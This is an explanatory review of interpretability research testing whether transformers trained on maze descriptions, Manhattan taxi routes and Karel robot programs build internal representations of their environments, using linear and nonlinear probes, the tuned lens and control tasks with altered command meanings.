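# Internal maps and program states in transformers trained on mazes, taxi routes and Karel programs

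## The question and the three kinds of training text

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If the tokens record a taxi's turns, the transformer receives only those turns, without a street map, coordinates or a picture of the city. The turns still follow rules, since a taxi can turn north only where a street runs north. Does a transformer trained on such sequences form an internal record of the environment that produced them, or does it learn only which tokens tend to follow which?

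In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe the second possibility as memorising "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that does not reflect the process generating the sequence. The difference matters because correlations that hold in the training data may fail on unfamiliar sequences. Small artificial worlds are better than ordinary prose for investigating this question, since nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article. In a maze, a street grid or a toy robot world, researchers can compute the environment state at every token, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next, and then search the network for those facts. Many call an internal representation that mirrors the structure of the environment a world model, though they disagree about whether the network must also use it.

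### Inside a transformer

The network first turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave each square of a maze its own token. This scheme doesn't mark the token for square (0,0) as closer to its neighbour (0,1) than to the far corner, so any geometry has to come from training.

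The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is a set of attention heads. At each position in the sequence, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and brings in a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from them. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in equations that amount to this:

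*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Here *h* stands for the vectors entering the layer and *h*″ for those leaving it. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, and later layers can use what earlier layers added to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

Training by next-token prediction starts from random weights. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the walls, streets or robot positions.

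A transformer's weights stay fixed once training ends, and they hold whatever the network has retained from its training sequences as a whole. The network computes its activations, including the residual stream, afresh for each sequence. The weights can therefore store an environment that never changes, but when every sequence has a new environment, the network has to represent it in the activations.

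### Probes and interventions

To look for a fact in the activations, researchers usually train a probe, a separate classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the fact. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained one for each square and each of four directions, and counted a total above 0.5 as a wall. When a linear probe succeeds on sequences outside its training set, the fact corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and a later layer could read it with equally simple arithmetic. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can extract facts that are encoded in more complicated ways. But it can also compute more of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the model.

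Decoding a fact from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the procedure. The probe is trained only after the model's training has finished, and its accuracy measures what the activations contain, independently of the model's task. In experiments on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it occurred only as random noise, so networks can evidently retain information incidentally.

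Interventions address this gap. A researcher runs the model, changes an activation partway through, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the output changes to match the altered fact. A good experiment also includes edits of similar size in random directions, since almost any large disturbance will change the output somehow.

Work on the board game Othello set the precedent for using both methods on a model of this kind. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games, each written as a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. The text never showed the board, and because each move flips enemy discs, the colour on a square can change long after a player fills it. The trained model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers cut every game with one of the four possible opening moves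 from the training data, the rate rose only to 0.02%, so recall of whole games cannot explain the performance. A nonlinear probe recovered the contents of the squares with an error as low as 1.7%, against about 26% on an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a board with one disc changed, the predicted moves shifted to suit the new board. Linear probes never got below 20% error because, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for "black" reverses with every turn. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a vector to the residual stream at each layer flipped a disc as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edit. Yuan and Søgaard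 (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and concluded that all of them recover the board layout.

Othello always starts from the same position, and the move list determines every later position. Training texts for mazes, taxi rides and Karel programs differ from Othello's in what they state and what the model must work out.

### Maze text

The maze models train on text from a software library that Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, built for the purpose. One of its five-by-five mazes looks like this, with most of the connections left out and plain words in place of the special tokens that mark each part:

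> **Connections:** (0,0)–(1,0); (2,0)–(3,0); (4,1)–(4,0); … (2,4)–(2,3); … (1,3)–(1,4)
>
> **Origin:** (1,3)  **Target:** (2,3)
>
> **Path:** (1,3) (0,3) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0) (3,0) (4,0) (4,1) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4) (3,4) (2,4) (2,3)

The full list has 24 connections in random order. After training, researchers give the model everything up to the path and let it generate the rest.

This text states every connection in the maze, but in no useful order. In the example, the target is directly below the origin, but a wall separates the two squares, so the only route between them takes 15 steps. No entry describes the wall, which can be inferred only from the absence of a connection between (1,3) and (2,3) among all 24 entries. Finding the route likewise requires chaining together entries that are far apart in the prompt.

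Memorising layouts would not help much either, because the library generates mazes at random, and its developers found that exact duplicates were negligibly rare even in large datasets. The weights can store what all mazes share, such as which squares are next to each other on the grid, but the model has to work out from each prompt which neighbouring squares connect in that maze.

### Taxi text

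In the taxi experiments the environment stays fixed and the text never describes it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers on rides through it. A ride in their format might read as follows, with invented numbers for the intersections:

> intersection 812, intersection 3307, N, N, NE, E, E, S, end

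The first two tokens of each sequence give the origin and the destination. The rest are compass directions, drawn from a set of eight, and a final token that ends the ride. The researchers started from records of real taxi trips but computed the routes themselves. One training set contains shortest paths, another contains shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and the third contains random walks. The sets range from 2.9 million to 91 million sequences. No pair of origin and destination appears in both the training and the test data, so a model cannot pass the test by repeating a ride it memorised for the same pair.

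The text omits every intersection between the first and the last. "N" leads to a different place from each intersection, and the sequence doesn't identify that place. The model has no street map on which to trace the ride, but it does have millions of rides over the same streets. A ride that reached its destination in a single turn would reveal one street directly. Longer rides constrain several streets jointly, because their turns together must lead from the origin to the destination. Anything the model learns about the city this way must be stored in its weights.

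The taxi's position changes with every turn and differs from ride to ride, so the model must compute it in the activations from the origin, the turns so far and what it has learned about the streets. Whether a continuation is valid depends on both the current intersection and the destination, and there are about 21 million possible combinations of the two. Vafa and colleagues write that a model that recovered the structure behind these sequences would provide a map of the city "without ever mapping it".

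### Karel text

Karel is a teaching language, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles and can leave or pick up markers. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer with 350 million parameters (adjustable weights) on 500,000 examples. Each example has five pairs of eight-by-eight grids, showing the situation before and after a program runs, and then the program itself. The text lists the grids row by row with one token per square, so the ten grids take up 640 tokens. Here is a miniature version with one pair of grids, each two rows high and three squares wide:

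> **Start:** robot facing east, empty, empty / empty, empty, empty
>
> **End:** empty, empty, empty / empty, marker, robot facing east
>
> **Program:** move, turnRight, move, putMarker, turnLeft, move

These six commands take the robot through five intermediate situations that the text doesn't show. After the third command, the robot stands in the middle of the lower row, facing south. The model has to predict the next token, putMarker, without a grid showing the robot's position. In the tests, the model writes the program itself, so the relevant situation is the one its own commands have produced so far.

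The text doesn't define the commands either. For example, the move command has no effect when an obstacle is in the way, and the only evidence for that rule is how the programs relate to the grids. Karel text therefore combines properties of the other two kinds. The grids vary between examples, as mazes do, while the meanings of the commands stay fixed, like the streets of Manhattan, so the weights can store them. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new situation and the researchers can match every token to the correct state of the robot.

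### What a positive finding would mean

A maze prompt states every connection, so it would be unsurprising to find the connections in the activations, spread over the positions where the text gave them. Finding the whole layout at one position would be more informative. Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for it at the last token before the path begins, which comes after the complete description of the maze. Finding it there would mean that the model builds a layout from the shuffled list as it processes the prompt, but not that it has stored any maze beforehand.

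Saying that the taxi model "has a map" can mean several things. A probe that reads off the current intersection shows that the model tracks its position, but not that it represents which intersection each turn leads to or uses that knowledge when it picks a turn. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) distinguish these capacities and dispute the earlier conclusion of Vafa and colleagues that the taxi models fell far short of the true street map.

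The Karel training text never gives the robot's position partway through a program. If a probe can recover that position from the model's activations, that would suggest the model has learned what the commands do and keeps track of their effects. Alternatively, the activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, and the probe might itself learn to execute the commands, because it is trained on the correct intermediate positions.

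None of these findings would show that the model uses the decoded information. In the maze, the test is to add a connection to the model's internal layout and see whether its path now runs through a wall. In the taxi model, the test is to shift the encoded position and see whether the next turn suits the new intersection. For Karel, Jin and Rinard instead changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes on the same activations. This is relevant to the worry about the probe, but it cannot show that the model depends on the robot's position when it writes the next command. The maze research shows that there can be a gap between decoding and use even when decoding works well. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers had decoded maze connections with linear probes but struggled to intervene on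 the features those probes identified.

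## Reading the maze layout from one internal vector

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested whether a transformer gathers the shuffled connection list into one internal vector before it starts its path. They trained models with many different settings, examined two closely, and could read the maze layout from that vector in one of them.

### The mazes and the two models

The experiments use three types of maze. Branching mazes come from randomised depth-first search, which starts in one square, opens a passage to a random unvisited neighbour, moves there and repeats. At a dead end, it backs up to the last square with an unvisited neighbour. It never opens a passage into a visited square, so the maze has no loops and exactly one route connects any two squares. Forkless mazes have no branches, so each is a single winding corridor that leaves much of the grid empty. To make looped mazes, the library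 starts from a branching maze and gives each remaining interior wall a 10% chance of opening. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain in their account of the library that, in all three types, the origin and target are random squares from the connected part of the maze, and a standard search algorithm computes the shortest path between them.

The two models have the nicknames hallway and jirpy:

| | hallway | jirpy |
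|---|---|---|
| Training mazes | 3 million, all forkless | 5 million, varied and branching, used six times over |
| Tokens it learned to predict | the whole sequence | the path only |
| Layers | 6 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Length of the residual stream vector | 128 | 256 |
| Parameters | about 1.2 million | about 9.6 million |

The counts in the last row come from the paper's main text, but a table in its appendix swaps them. The main text is right. It matches both a poster on the same work by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, and a rough calculation. A standard transformer layer has roughly 12*d*² weights, where *d* is the length of the vector. Excluding embeddings, six layers with *d* = 128 have about 1.2 million weights, and twelve layers with *d* = 256 have about 9.4 million.

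The two models also had to learn different things. In a corridor, a model only has to choose which way to set off and then follow the passage. In a branching maze, it must choose a path at every fork, and a wrong turn may lead to a dead end many steps later.

### Four probes for every square

The probes, one for each side of each square, take in the residual stream at the path-start token, the marker that ends the prompt. A probe predicts a wall when

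*R*ₗ · *p*ₗ(*x*, *y*, direction) > 0.5

Here *R*ₗ is the residual stream vector at that token and layer *l*, and *p*ₗ is the probe's list of coefficients for the square at (*x*, *y*) and one of the four directions. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A six-by-six maze needs 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for all of jirpy's layers. All 144 probes for a layer take the same 256-number vector as input, so if they succeed, the whole layout must be available in that vector.

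The probes did succeed in jirpy. Their accuracy, averaged over squares, directions and 15,000 mazes, peaked at layer 2 and then declined through the later layers. Accuracy followed the same pattern in the other models that solved mazes well and had probe accuracies above 90%, peaking at layer 2 in four-fifths of them and at layer 3 in the rest. In models that solved mazes poorly, the layout often became readable only at later layers, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80%.

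These percentages are less impressive than they look, because many walls are the same in every maze. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that probes on the outer edge can score 100% by always predicting a wall. The same reasoning gives a baseline for the whole maze. Of the 144 sides in a six-by-six grid, 24 lie on the outer boundary and always have a wall. The other 120 are the 60 possible connections, each counted from both squares. A branching maze that reaches all 36 squares without a loop has 35 connections, which leaves 70 of these sides open and 50 walled. Someone who had never seen the maze could therefore get 94 of the 144 sides right, or 65%, by predicting a wall on every outer side and an opening everywhere else. Probes can do at least that well, since each one can learn the more common answer for its own side. In looped mazes, the extra openings raise the baseline to about 69%.

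Accuracy is therefore more informative with the boundary left out. If a set of probes is 90% accurate overall and makes no mistakes on the outer walls, it is 88% accurate on the inner sides, compared with 58% for always guessing "open". Under the same assumption, 80% overall corresponds to 76% on the inner sides. So probes on the good models did much better than guessing, and even some of the poor models had partial information about the layout.

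The paper's abstract somewhat overstates the result when it says the probes can faithfully reconstruct the entire maze. At 90% accuracy, the probes get about 14 of the 144 sides wrong in an average maze, and the drawings of reconstructed mazes mark walls that the probes missed or added. In a maze without loops, one misplaced wall can cut off the only route to the target.

The probes could also exceed 65% by using cruder information, the number of openings each square has. A square's token appears in the connection list once for each of its openings, so attention can approximate these counts by averaging over the list. A square with three openings probably has one on any given side. But counts don't fully determine the layout. In a two-by-two block, for example, two horizontal openings give every square the same count as two vertical openings would. To get the whole maze right, the model has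 to keep track of which two squares each entry joins.

That may explain why the layout appears so early. Building it takes no search or long chain of steps. One layer could combine the two squares of each entry, and the next could collect all the combined entries at the path-start token. The probe results are consistent with this account but don't test it. If the account is right, the vector is more like a compact copy of the connection list than a plan for getting through the maze.

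### Embeddings, attention heads and early predictions

Other parts of the networks also reflect the mazes, though not always the particular maze in the prompt. One is the embedding, the vector the network first assigns to each token. After training, squares close together on the grid had similar embeddings, although the correlation held only over short distances. Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that nearness in the text cannot explain this by itself, because the library shuffles the connection list. But shuffling leaves each entry intact, and every entry puts two neighbouring squares side by side, so the training text still contains plenty of evidence about which squares adjoin.

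Later research found that networks tend to do this even when the task doesn't require it. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers and other sequence models to memorise the links of a fixed graph. The learned embeddings reflected distances across the whole graph, even between points that never occurred together in training. A lookup table of links would have fitted the data equally well, and the researchers argue that neither limited capacity nor the demands of the task explains why the models did not learn one.

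The embedding of a square is the same in every maze, so it can store the grid that all mazes share but not the walls of any one of them. To find components that respond to the walls, Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured how much each attention head in hallway contributes to the right answer, with a method called direct logit attribution. For a head with output *R*, the contribution is the average over many prompts of

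LayerNorm(*R*) · (*E*(correct token) − mean *E*(all other tokens))

*E* is a token's embedding, and LayerNorm rescales the network's vectors. A large positive value means the head pushes the prediction towards the correct next square.

The researchers named one head in hallway's last layer an adjacency head. At each step of the path, it put almost all of its attention on squares directly connected to the current one. Across 200 samples, the small remainder went to squares an odd number of steps away. These are mainly neighbouring squares behind a wall. Squares on a grid alternate like the colours of a chessboard, so any path around a wall to a neighbouring square takes an odd number of steps. The head must depend on the prompt, because the embeddings alone do not show whether a wall separates two neighbouring squares.

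Two other heads in hallway seem to process information about the target. One attends to earlier occurrences of the current square, mostly in the part of the prompt that names the target. This could signal when to stop. The other attends to the marker just after the target, and the researchers suspect that a later head uses this to locate the target.

All of this evidence is correlational. Ivanitskiy and colleagues left it to future work to disable the heads and see whether the paths get worse. In the published version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2024), they call the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary.

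For jirpy, the researchers used a tuned lens, which estimates a model's next-token prediction from its intermediate layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues keep the model fixed and train a "translator" for each layer. The translator converts that layer's vectors into the form that the last layer produces, and the model's final step then turns them into probabilities. Training brings these probabilities as close as possible to the model's eventual output, so it doesn't use the correct walls, which the maze probes were trained on.

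Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied the lens to the squares along the path in 50 of jirpy's solutions. They summed the probability on all neighbouring squares and, separately, on the neighbours that the maze connects to the current square. After the first layer, the lens output already largely indicated whether a square would come next. After layer 2, where the probes perform best, connected neighbours gained probability relative to walled-off ones, and this difference grew in later layers.

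This gives evidence that the probes can't, because it concerns positions where jirpy has to choose a step. It shows that information about the walls reaches those positions early, though the timing is less certain. Barez and colleagues warn that a translator learns to match the final output, so it can skip intermediate steps and show a prediction before the model has finished computing it.

### How well the models solve mazes

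If the models used an accurate layout at every step, their paths would rarely cross walls. The researchers gave both models 256 unseen six-by-six mazes of each type and had them generate complete paths. A path obeys the walls if every step follows an open connection, even if it doubles back, and it reaches the target if it ends there, even if it crossed walls on the way.

| | Forkless | Branching | Looped |
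|---|---|---|---|
| **hallway:** reaches the target | 87.1% | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| obeys the walls | 54.3% | 37.5% | 49.6% |
| matches the reference shortest path | 38.3% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| **jirpy:** reaches the target | 64.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| obeys the walls | 53.5% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| matches the reference shortest path | 38.7% | 82.4% | 70.7% |

Looped mazes can have several equally short routes, so the bottom row in each group underestimates success there.

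On branching mazes, jirpy reached the target in 99.2% of runs but obeyed the walls in only 84.0%. It went through a wall in 41 of the 256 mazes and still reached the target in at least 39 of those, so nearly all of its failures were wall crossings rather than failures to reach the target.

The difference is much wider on larger mazes. On seven-by-seven branching mazes, which are more densely connected than any mazes of that size in its training data, jirpy still reached the target in 98.4% of runs but obeyed the walls in only 29.7%. It can evidently reach the target without having, or following, a correct layout.

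The first step is the hardest for jirpy. On six-by-six branching mazes, it chose the correct first step 86.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for a randomly chosen later step before the end. The first step usually requires working out which passage leads to the target. At later steps, the path so far rules out going back, and many squares have only one other exit.

Jirpy might cross walls because the layout in its activations is wrong in those places, or because it fails to follow a correct layout. Checking whether the walls it crosses are the ones the probes miss could distinguish between these explanations, but the overall percentages can't.

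A readable layout is not necessary for good performance either. In their sweep over different settings, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found models that solved mazes well even though linear probes could not recover the maze from them. The very best models had a linear layout, and jirpy scored highest on both measures. This suggests the layout helps, or that whatever produces a good solver also tends to produce a readable layout. The researchers chose jirpy because it was the best, so its probe results show what such a network can develop rather than what is typical.

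Hallway had no clear linear representation of the maze. This supports the case for jirpy by showing that probes of this form don't extract a layout from just any network trained on mazes. On the poster, the researchers also conclude that models which only need to follow paths do not form world models, but the comparison doesn't establish that. Hallway is an eighth of jirpy's size, was trained only on corridors and learned to predict the whole sequence, and any of these differences might explain the result. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the layout is absent, since Hallway might encode it nonlinearly or across many positions. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

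Hallway is the model with the adjacency head, which distinguishes open neighbours from walled ones, but it has no clear linear representation of the maze layout at the path-start token. A model can therefore use the connections in a maze without first collecting them at that token.

### Whether the model consults the layout

The probes show that jirpy's vector at the path-start token contains most of the layout in a linearly readable form, though there is reason to doubt that any later layer needs to read it there. The next token is always the origin, which is given in the prompt, and jirpy predicted it correctly in every branching maze. That prediction doesn't depend on the walls, so the layout stored at this position can help only if the model attends back to it when choosing later steps. But at those steps the model can also attend directly to the connection list entries for the current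 square.

A much simpler task shows that this kind of bypass can happen. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions they identified did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. The model got its answer by attending to the relevant earlier token, and its final prediction did not need the depth summary that the probes had found. Further interventions suggested that the depth information does help to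 steer the attention.

Jirpy may work differently, because a maze requires many connections together, not just one earlier token. The maze layout also became readable in Jirpy over the same part of training in which its solutions improved. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence of a causal role.

Even a direct test would have to deal with a weakness of the probes themselves. The obvious experiment is to push the activation along a probe's direction and see whether the path changes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why that can fail even when the model does use the fact in question. In ordinary linear regression, the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of variation is

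weight = covariance with the fact / (variance + *λ*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, *λ* is zero, and a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a slight, accidental correlation. The probe decodes well but points in a direction that the network ignores.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a general language model, with probes for people's years of birth. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's, then compared the birth decade the model predicted with the second person's actual decade. With the unpenalised probe, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A suitable penalty reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 they got by searching directly for the most effective direction.

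If an edit along one of the maze probes' directions didn't change jirpy's path, jirpy might not use the layout, or the probe might have found the wrong direction. Spies and colleagues later succeeded in editing connections in similar maze models, but they found the features by another method.

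## Reading Karel program states, and checking that the probe is not doing the work

The maze probes tested for connections that the prompt had already listed. Karel text never includes the robot's position partway through a program, so if a probe recovers that position, either the model computed it or the probe did. Jin and Rinard first posted their study of this problem in 2023 and presented the final version at ICML in 2024. They probed the model and devised a control to distinguish these two explanations, then revised the control in a follow-up paper in 2024.

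### Writing programs to fit the grids

Besides move, the robot has four commands: turnRight and turnLeft turn it 90 degrees, and putMarker and pickMarker add a marker to its square or remove one. Jin and Rinard made the training programs by stringing together 6 to 10 commands at random, so the programs contain many wasted steps, such as a left turn followed immediately by a right turn.

The fully trained model wrote a program for each of 10,000 new problems in the same format, always taking the most probable next command. A program counted as correct only if it produced the right result from all five starting grids, and 92.4% of the programs were correct.

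The model did more than imitate its training programs. The programs it wrote were shorter on average than the random ones used to generate the grids, although training didn't reward short solutions. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that always choosing the most probable command partly explains the shorter length. But the programs also became more accurate over the second half of training, even as their lengths diverged from those in the training data.

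But a model could achieve high accuracy without tracking the robot from square to square. The grids already show how far the robot has to travel and which way it should end up facing, and a model could translate that into a standard sequence of commands. To find out whether the model represents the robot's intermediate positions, the researchers had to look at its activations.

### What the probes recovered

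As the model wrote each program, the researchers ran the commands written so far on the starting grids and paired the robot's correct state at each step with the model's activations. They averaged the activations over all layers, which left one vector of 1,024 numbers per step, and trained their probes on the pairs from 100,000 programs. Because of the averaging, the results cannot show which layers hold the information, whereas the layer-by-layer maze probes could.

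The probes predict the robot's position relative to its starting square, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Jin and Rinard call these three facts the abstract state, which leaves out the markers and the rest of the grid. The name comes from abstract interpretation, a method of analysing programs that tracks a simplified version of their state. For example, one can work out the sign of a product from the signs of its factors, without multiplying them.

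The overall score for a probe, called the semantic content, is the geometric mean of its three accuracies:

semantic content = (position accuracy × direction accuracy × obstacle accuracy)^(1/3)

One low accuracy reduces the semantic content score more than it would reduce an ordinary average. After a single command, for instance, the linear probe was right about the position 85.0% of the time, the direction 46.7% and the obstacle 73.7%. These accuracies give a semantic content of 66.4, whereas their ordinary average is 68.5.

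Jin and Rinard compared a linear probe with two small neural networks, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two. Over all steps, at the end of training, the semantic content for the current state was 63.2 for the linear probe, 79.1 with one hidden layer and 82.3 with two. The current state is the state just after the command that the model is about to write, so the probe has to get both the robot's situation so far and the model's next command from the activations.

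Much of the difference between the probes comes from the robot's direction. After one command, the probe with two hidden layers identified it 89.1% of the time, almost twice as often as the linear probe. The model may encode direction in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the larger probe may be calculating the direction from other information.

The researchers also considered whether the model was recalling results from its training data. The training text shows the outcome only of programs with at least six commands, while the test problems include shorter ones and the probes are applied to every intermediate step. If the model relied entirely on recall, it should have had nothing to draw on for the states after one to five commands. Yet the largest probe's position accuracy was highest for those states, falling steadily from 93.3% after one command to 74.9% after five and 62.9%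 after eight, as one would expect if errors build up from step to step.

The model may still rely partly on recall. The linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, the first length whose outcomes the model had seen, and Jin and Rinard interpret this as a sign of some retrieval. The steady decline in position accuracy counts against pure recall, but it doesn't show that the model, rather than the probe, is executing the commands, because a probe doing the calculation would also make more mistakes on longer programs.

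The timing doesn't settle this either. In the second half of training, semantic content rose with the share of correct programs, and the squared correlation between them was 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the probe. But the researchers took a snapshot only about every 5% of training, so each correlation uses roughly ten points, and any other quantity that improved steadily over the same period would also correlate with the share of correct programs.

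### States the program has not reached yet

The same method can test whether the activations contain information about future states. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the abstract state one and two commands ahead, and compared them with a baseline that takes the correct current state and assumes it won't change.

| | Current state | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
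| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline: no change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The baseline is hard to beat because two of the five commands affect only markers, and a single turn or step leaves part of the abstract state unchanged. The baseline outscores every probe one command ahead. Two commands ahead, only the probe with two hidden layers outscores it, by 1.7 points.

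This comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, because the baseline starts from the correct current state and the probes have to extract it from the activations. A probe that read the current state with a score of 82.3 and then predicted no change would score about 82.3% of 75.6, or 62, two commands ahead, plus a little for errors that happened to match the later state. The actual score was 77.3, so the activations must contain some information about what happens next.

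Some of that information could come straight from the prompt. The end grids show where the robot has to finish, and near the end of a program the final state is only a command or two away. The rest may come from the commands the model is about to generate. When the researchers made the model follow the original random programs instead of its own commands, the probes scored lower, especially for present and future states. That makes sense if the activations partly encode the model's upcoming commands, which determine the future states when the model writes the program itself. The model has no way to predict the next command in a random program.

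### A record of commands and a capable probe

None of these results rules out a simpler explanation, in which the activations contain a record of the grids and commands and the probe learns to execute them. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* (August 2024), Jin compares the probe to a forensics analyst who is given a pile of data and told to find the robot's movements in it. The analyst might find the movements, or might find only the raw commands and work out the movements by following them.

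The text contains everything needed for the second approach, because the starting grids and the commands together determine every intermediate state. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. To exclude cases like this, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) includes a check that the supposed world model is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task.

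Using only linear probes would reduce the risk that the probe computes the answer itself, but could miss nonlinear encodings. The usual check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference, called selectivity, is small if the probe can learn arbitrary answers as easily as real ones.

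Jin and Rinard argue that random labels are an unsuitable control for programs. Giving each state a random label destroys the relation between one state and the next, so a probe that had learned to execute commands would fail on these labels. It would then appear highly selective even if the model had contributed only a list of commands. A useful control has to keep the rules consistent but make them different from the ones the model learned.

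### Giving the commands new meanings

The researchers' solution is to change what the commands mean only when calculating the correct answers for the probe, leaving the model, its programs and its activations unchanged. They then train a new probe on the old activations and see how well it predicts the movements of a robot that follows the new rules.

If the activations contain only a record of the commands, the new probe should learn the new rules about as well as the old probe learned the real ones. If the activations represent the robot's actual situation, the new probe should do worse, because nothing in training would have led the model to represent a robot that follows the new rules.

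Jin and Rinard used two sets of new meanings for the Karel commands. The "flip" set swaps turnRight and turnLeft and leaves the other commands unchanged. The "adversarial" set changes every command: move turns the robot left, turnRight moves it forward, turnLeft turns it right, pickMarker turns it right and putMarker turns it left.

A robot starts at (0,0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby, and runs the program "move, turnRight, move". The first coordinate increases to the east and the second to the north.

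| After the command | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | (0,1), north | (0,1), north | (0,0), west |
| turnRight | (0,1), east | (0,1), west | (−1,0), west |
| move | (1,1), east | (−1,1), west | (−1,0), south |

The flipped robot is a mirror image of the original one, so a probe could find the original state in the activations and reflect it without knowing which commands led there. This doesn't work for the adversarial robot, because two programs that end in the same state under the original meanings can end in different states under the adversarial ones. For example, "turnRight, move, turnLeft, move, turnRight" ends at (1,1) facing east under the original meanings, like the earlier program. Under the adversarial meanings, it ends at (−1,1) facing west, while the earlier program ends at (−1,0) facing south. A probe needs more information about the commands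 to tell the two programs apart.

For the current state, the flip meanings reduced the semantic content by 1.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the probe, and the adversarial meanings reduced it by 6.2 to 12.4 points. For past states, the drop was small with the strongest probe. With that probe, the adversarial drop also did not correlate significantly with the model's improving accuracy over the second half of training, for either past or current states.

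### What a partial drop can rule out

Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations contain only a record of commands because of these drops in the probe's score. They argue that one set of new command meanings is enough to rule it out if the score clearly falls, since a probe using only such a record should score equally well under any consistent rules.

The drops are only partial. The strongest probe scored 82.3 on the original current state and lost at most 12.4 points, so it still scored about 70 under the adversarial meanings. There was no reason for the model to represent the adversarial robot's state, so the probe must have computed much of it from other information. The activations evidently contain a good deal of information about which commands the model wrote, which is unsurprising because each new command has to fit the ones before it.

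The record therefore exists, and the activations may also contain the robot's state. A drop in the probe's score under the new meanings supports this. With the original meanings, the probe may read the state directly, calculate it from the record or combine the two, while with the new meanings it has to calculate more. The drop measures only how much harder the second task is, so it doesn't show how much of the original score is due to the model and how much is due to the probe.

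The result of this control depends heavily on the choice of probe. The 2023 version of the study used only a linear probe, whose accuracy on past states under the new meanings barely exceeded random guessing. The strongest probe in the final version, which can do more computation, lost little accuracy on past states. The linear probe's result had looked like strong evidence that the activations contained the real states and little else that a probe could use.

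The remaining drop counts against the record account only if the new rules are no harder than the old ones, and the adversarial rules are probably harder. Originally, two of the five commands turn the robot, one moves it and two leave its position and direction unchanged. Under the adversarial meanings, four commands turn it and one moves it, so a probe working from the record has to track about twice as many turns to find the robot's direction. The probe would probably lose some accuracy even if the model represented nothing about the robot.

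The flip rules are fairer in this respect because they contain as many left turns, right turns and moves as the original rules. But they are easier to derive from the real state by reflection, so they can produce only a small drop even if the model represents that state perfectly, and a small drop is easier to explain in other ways.

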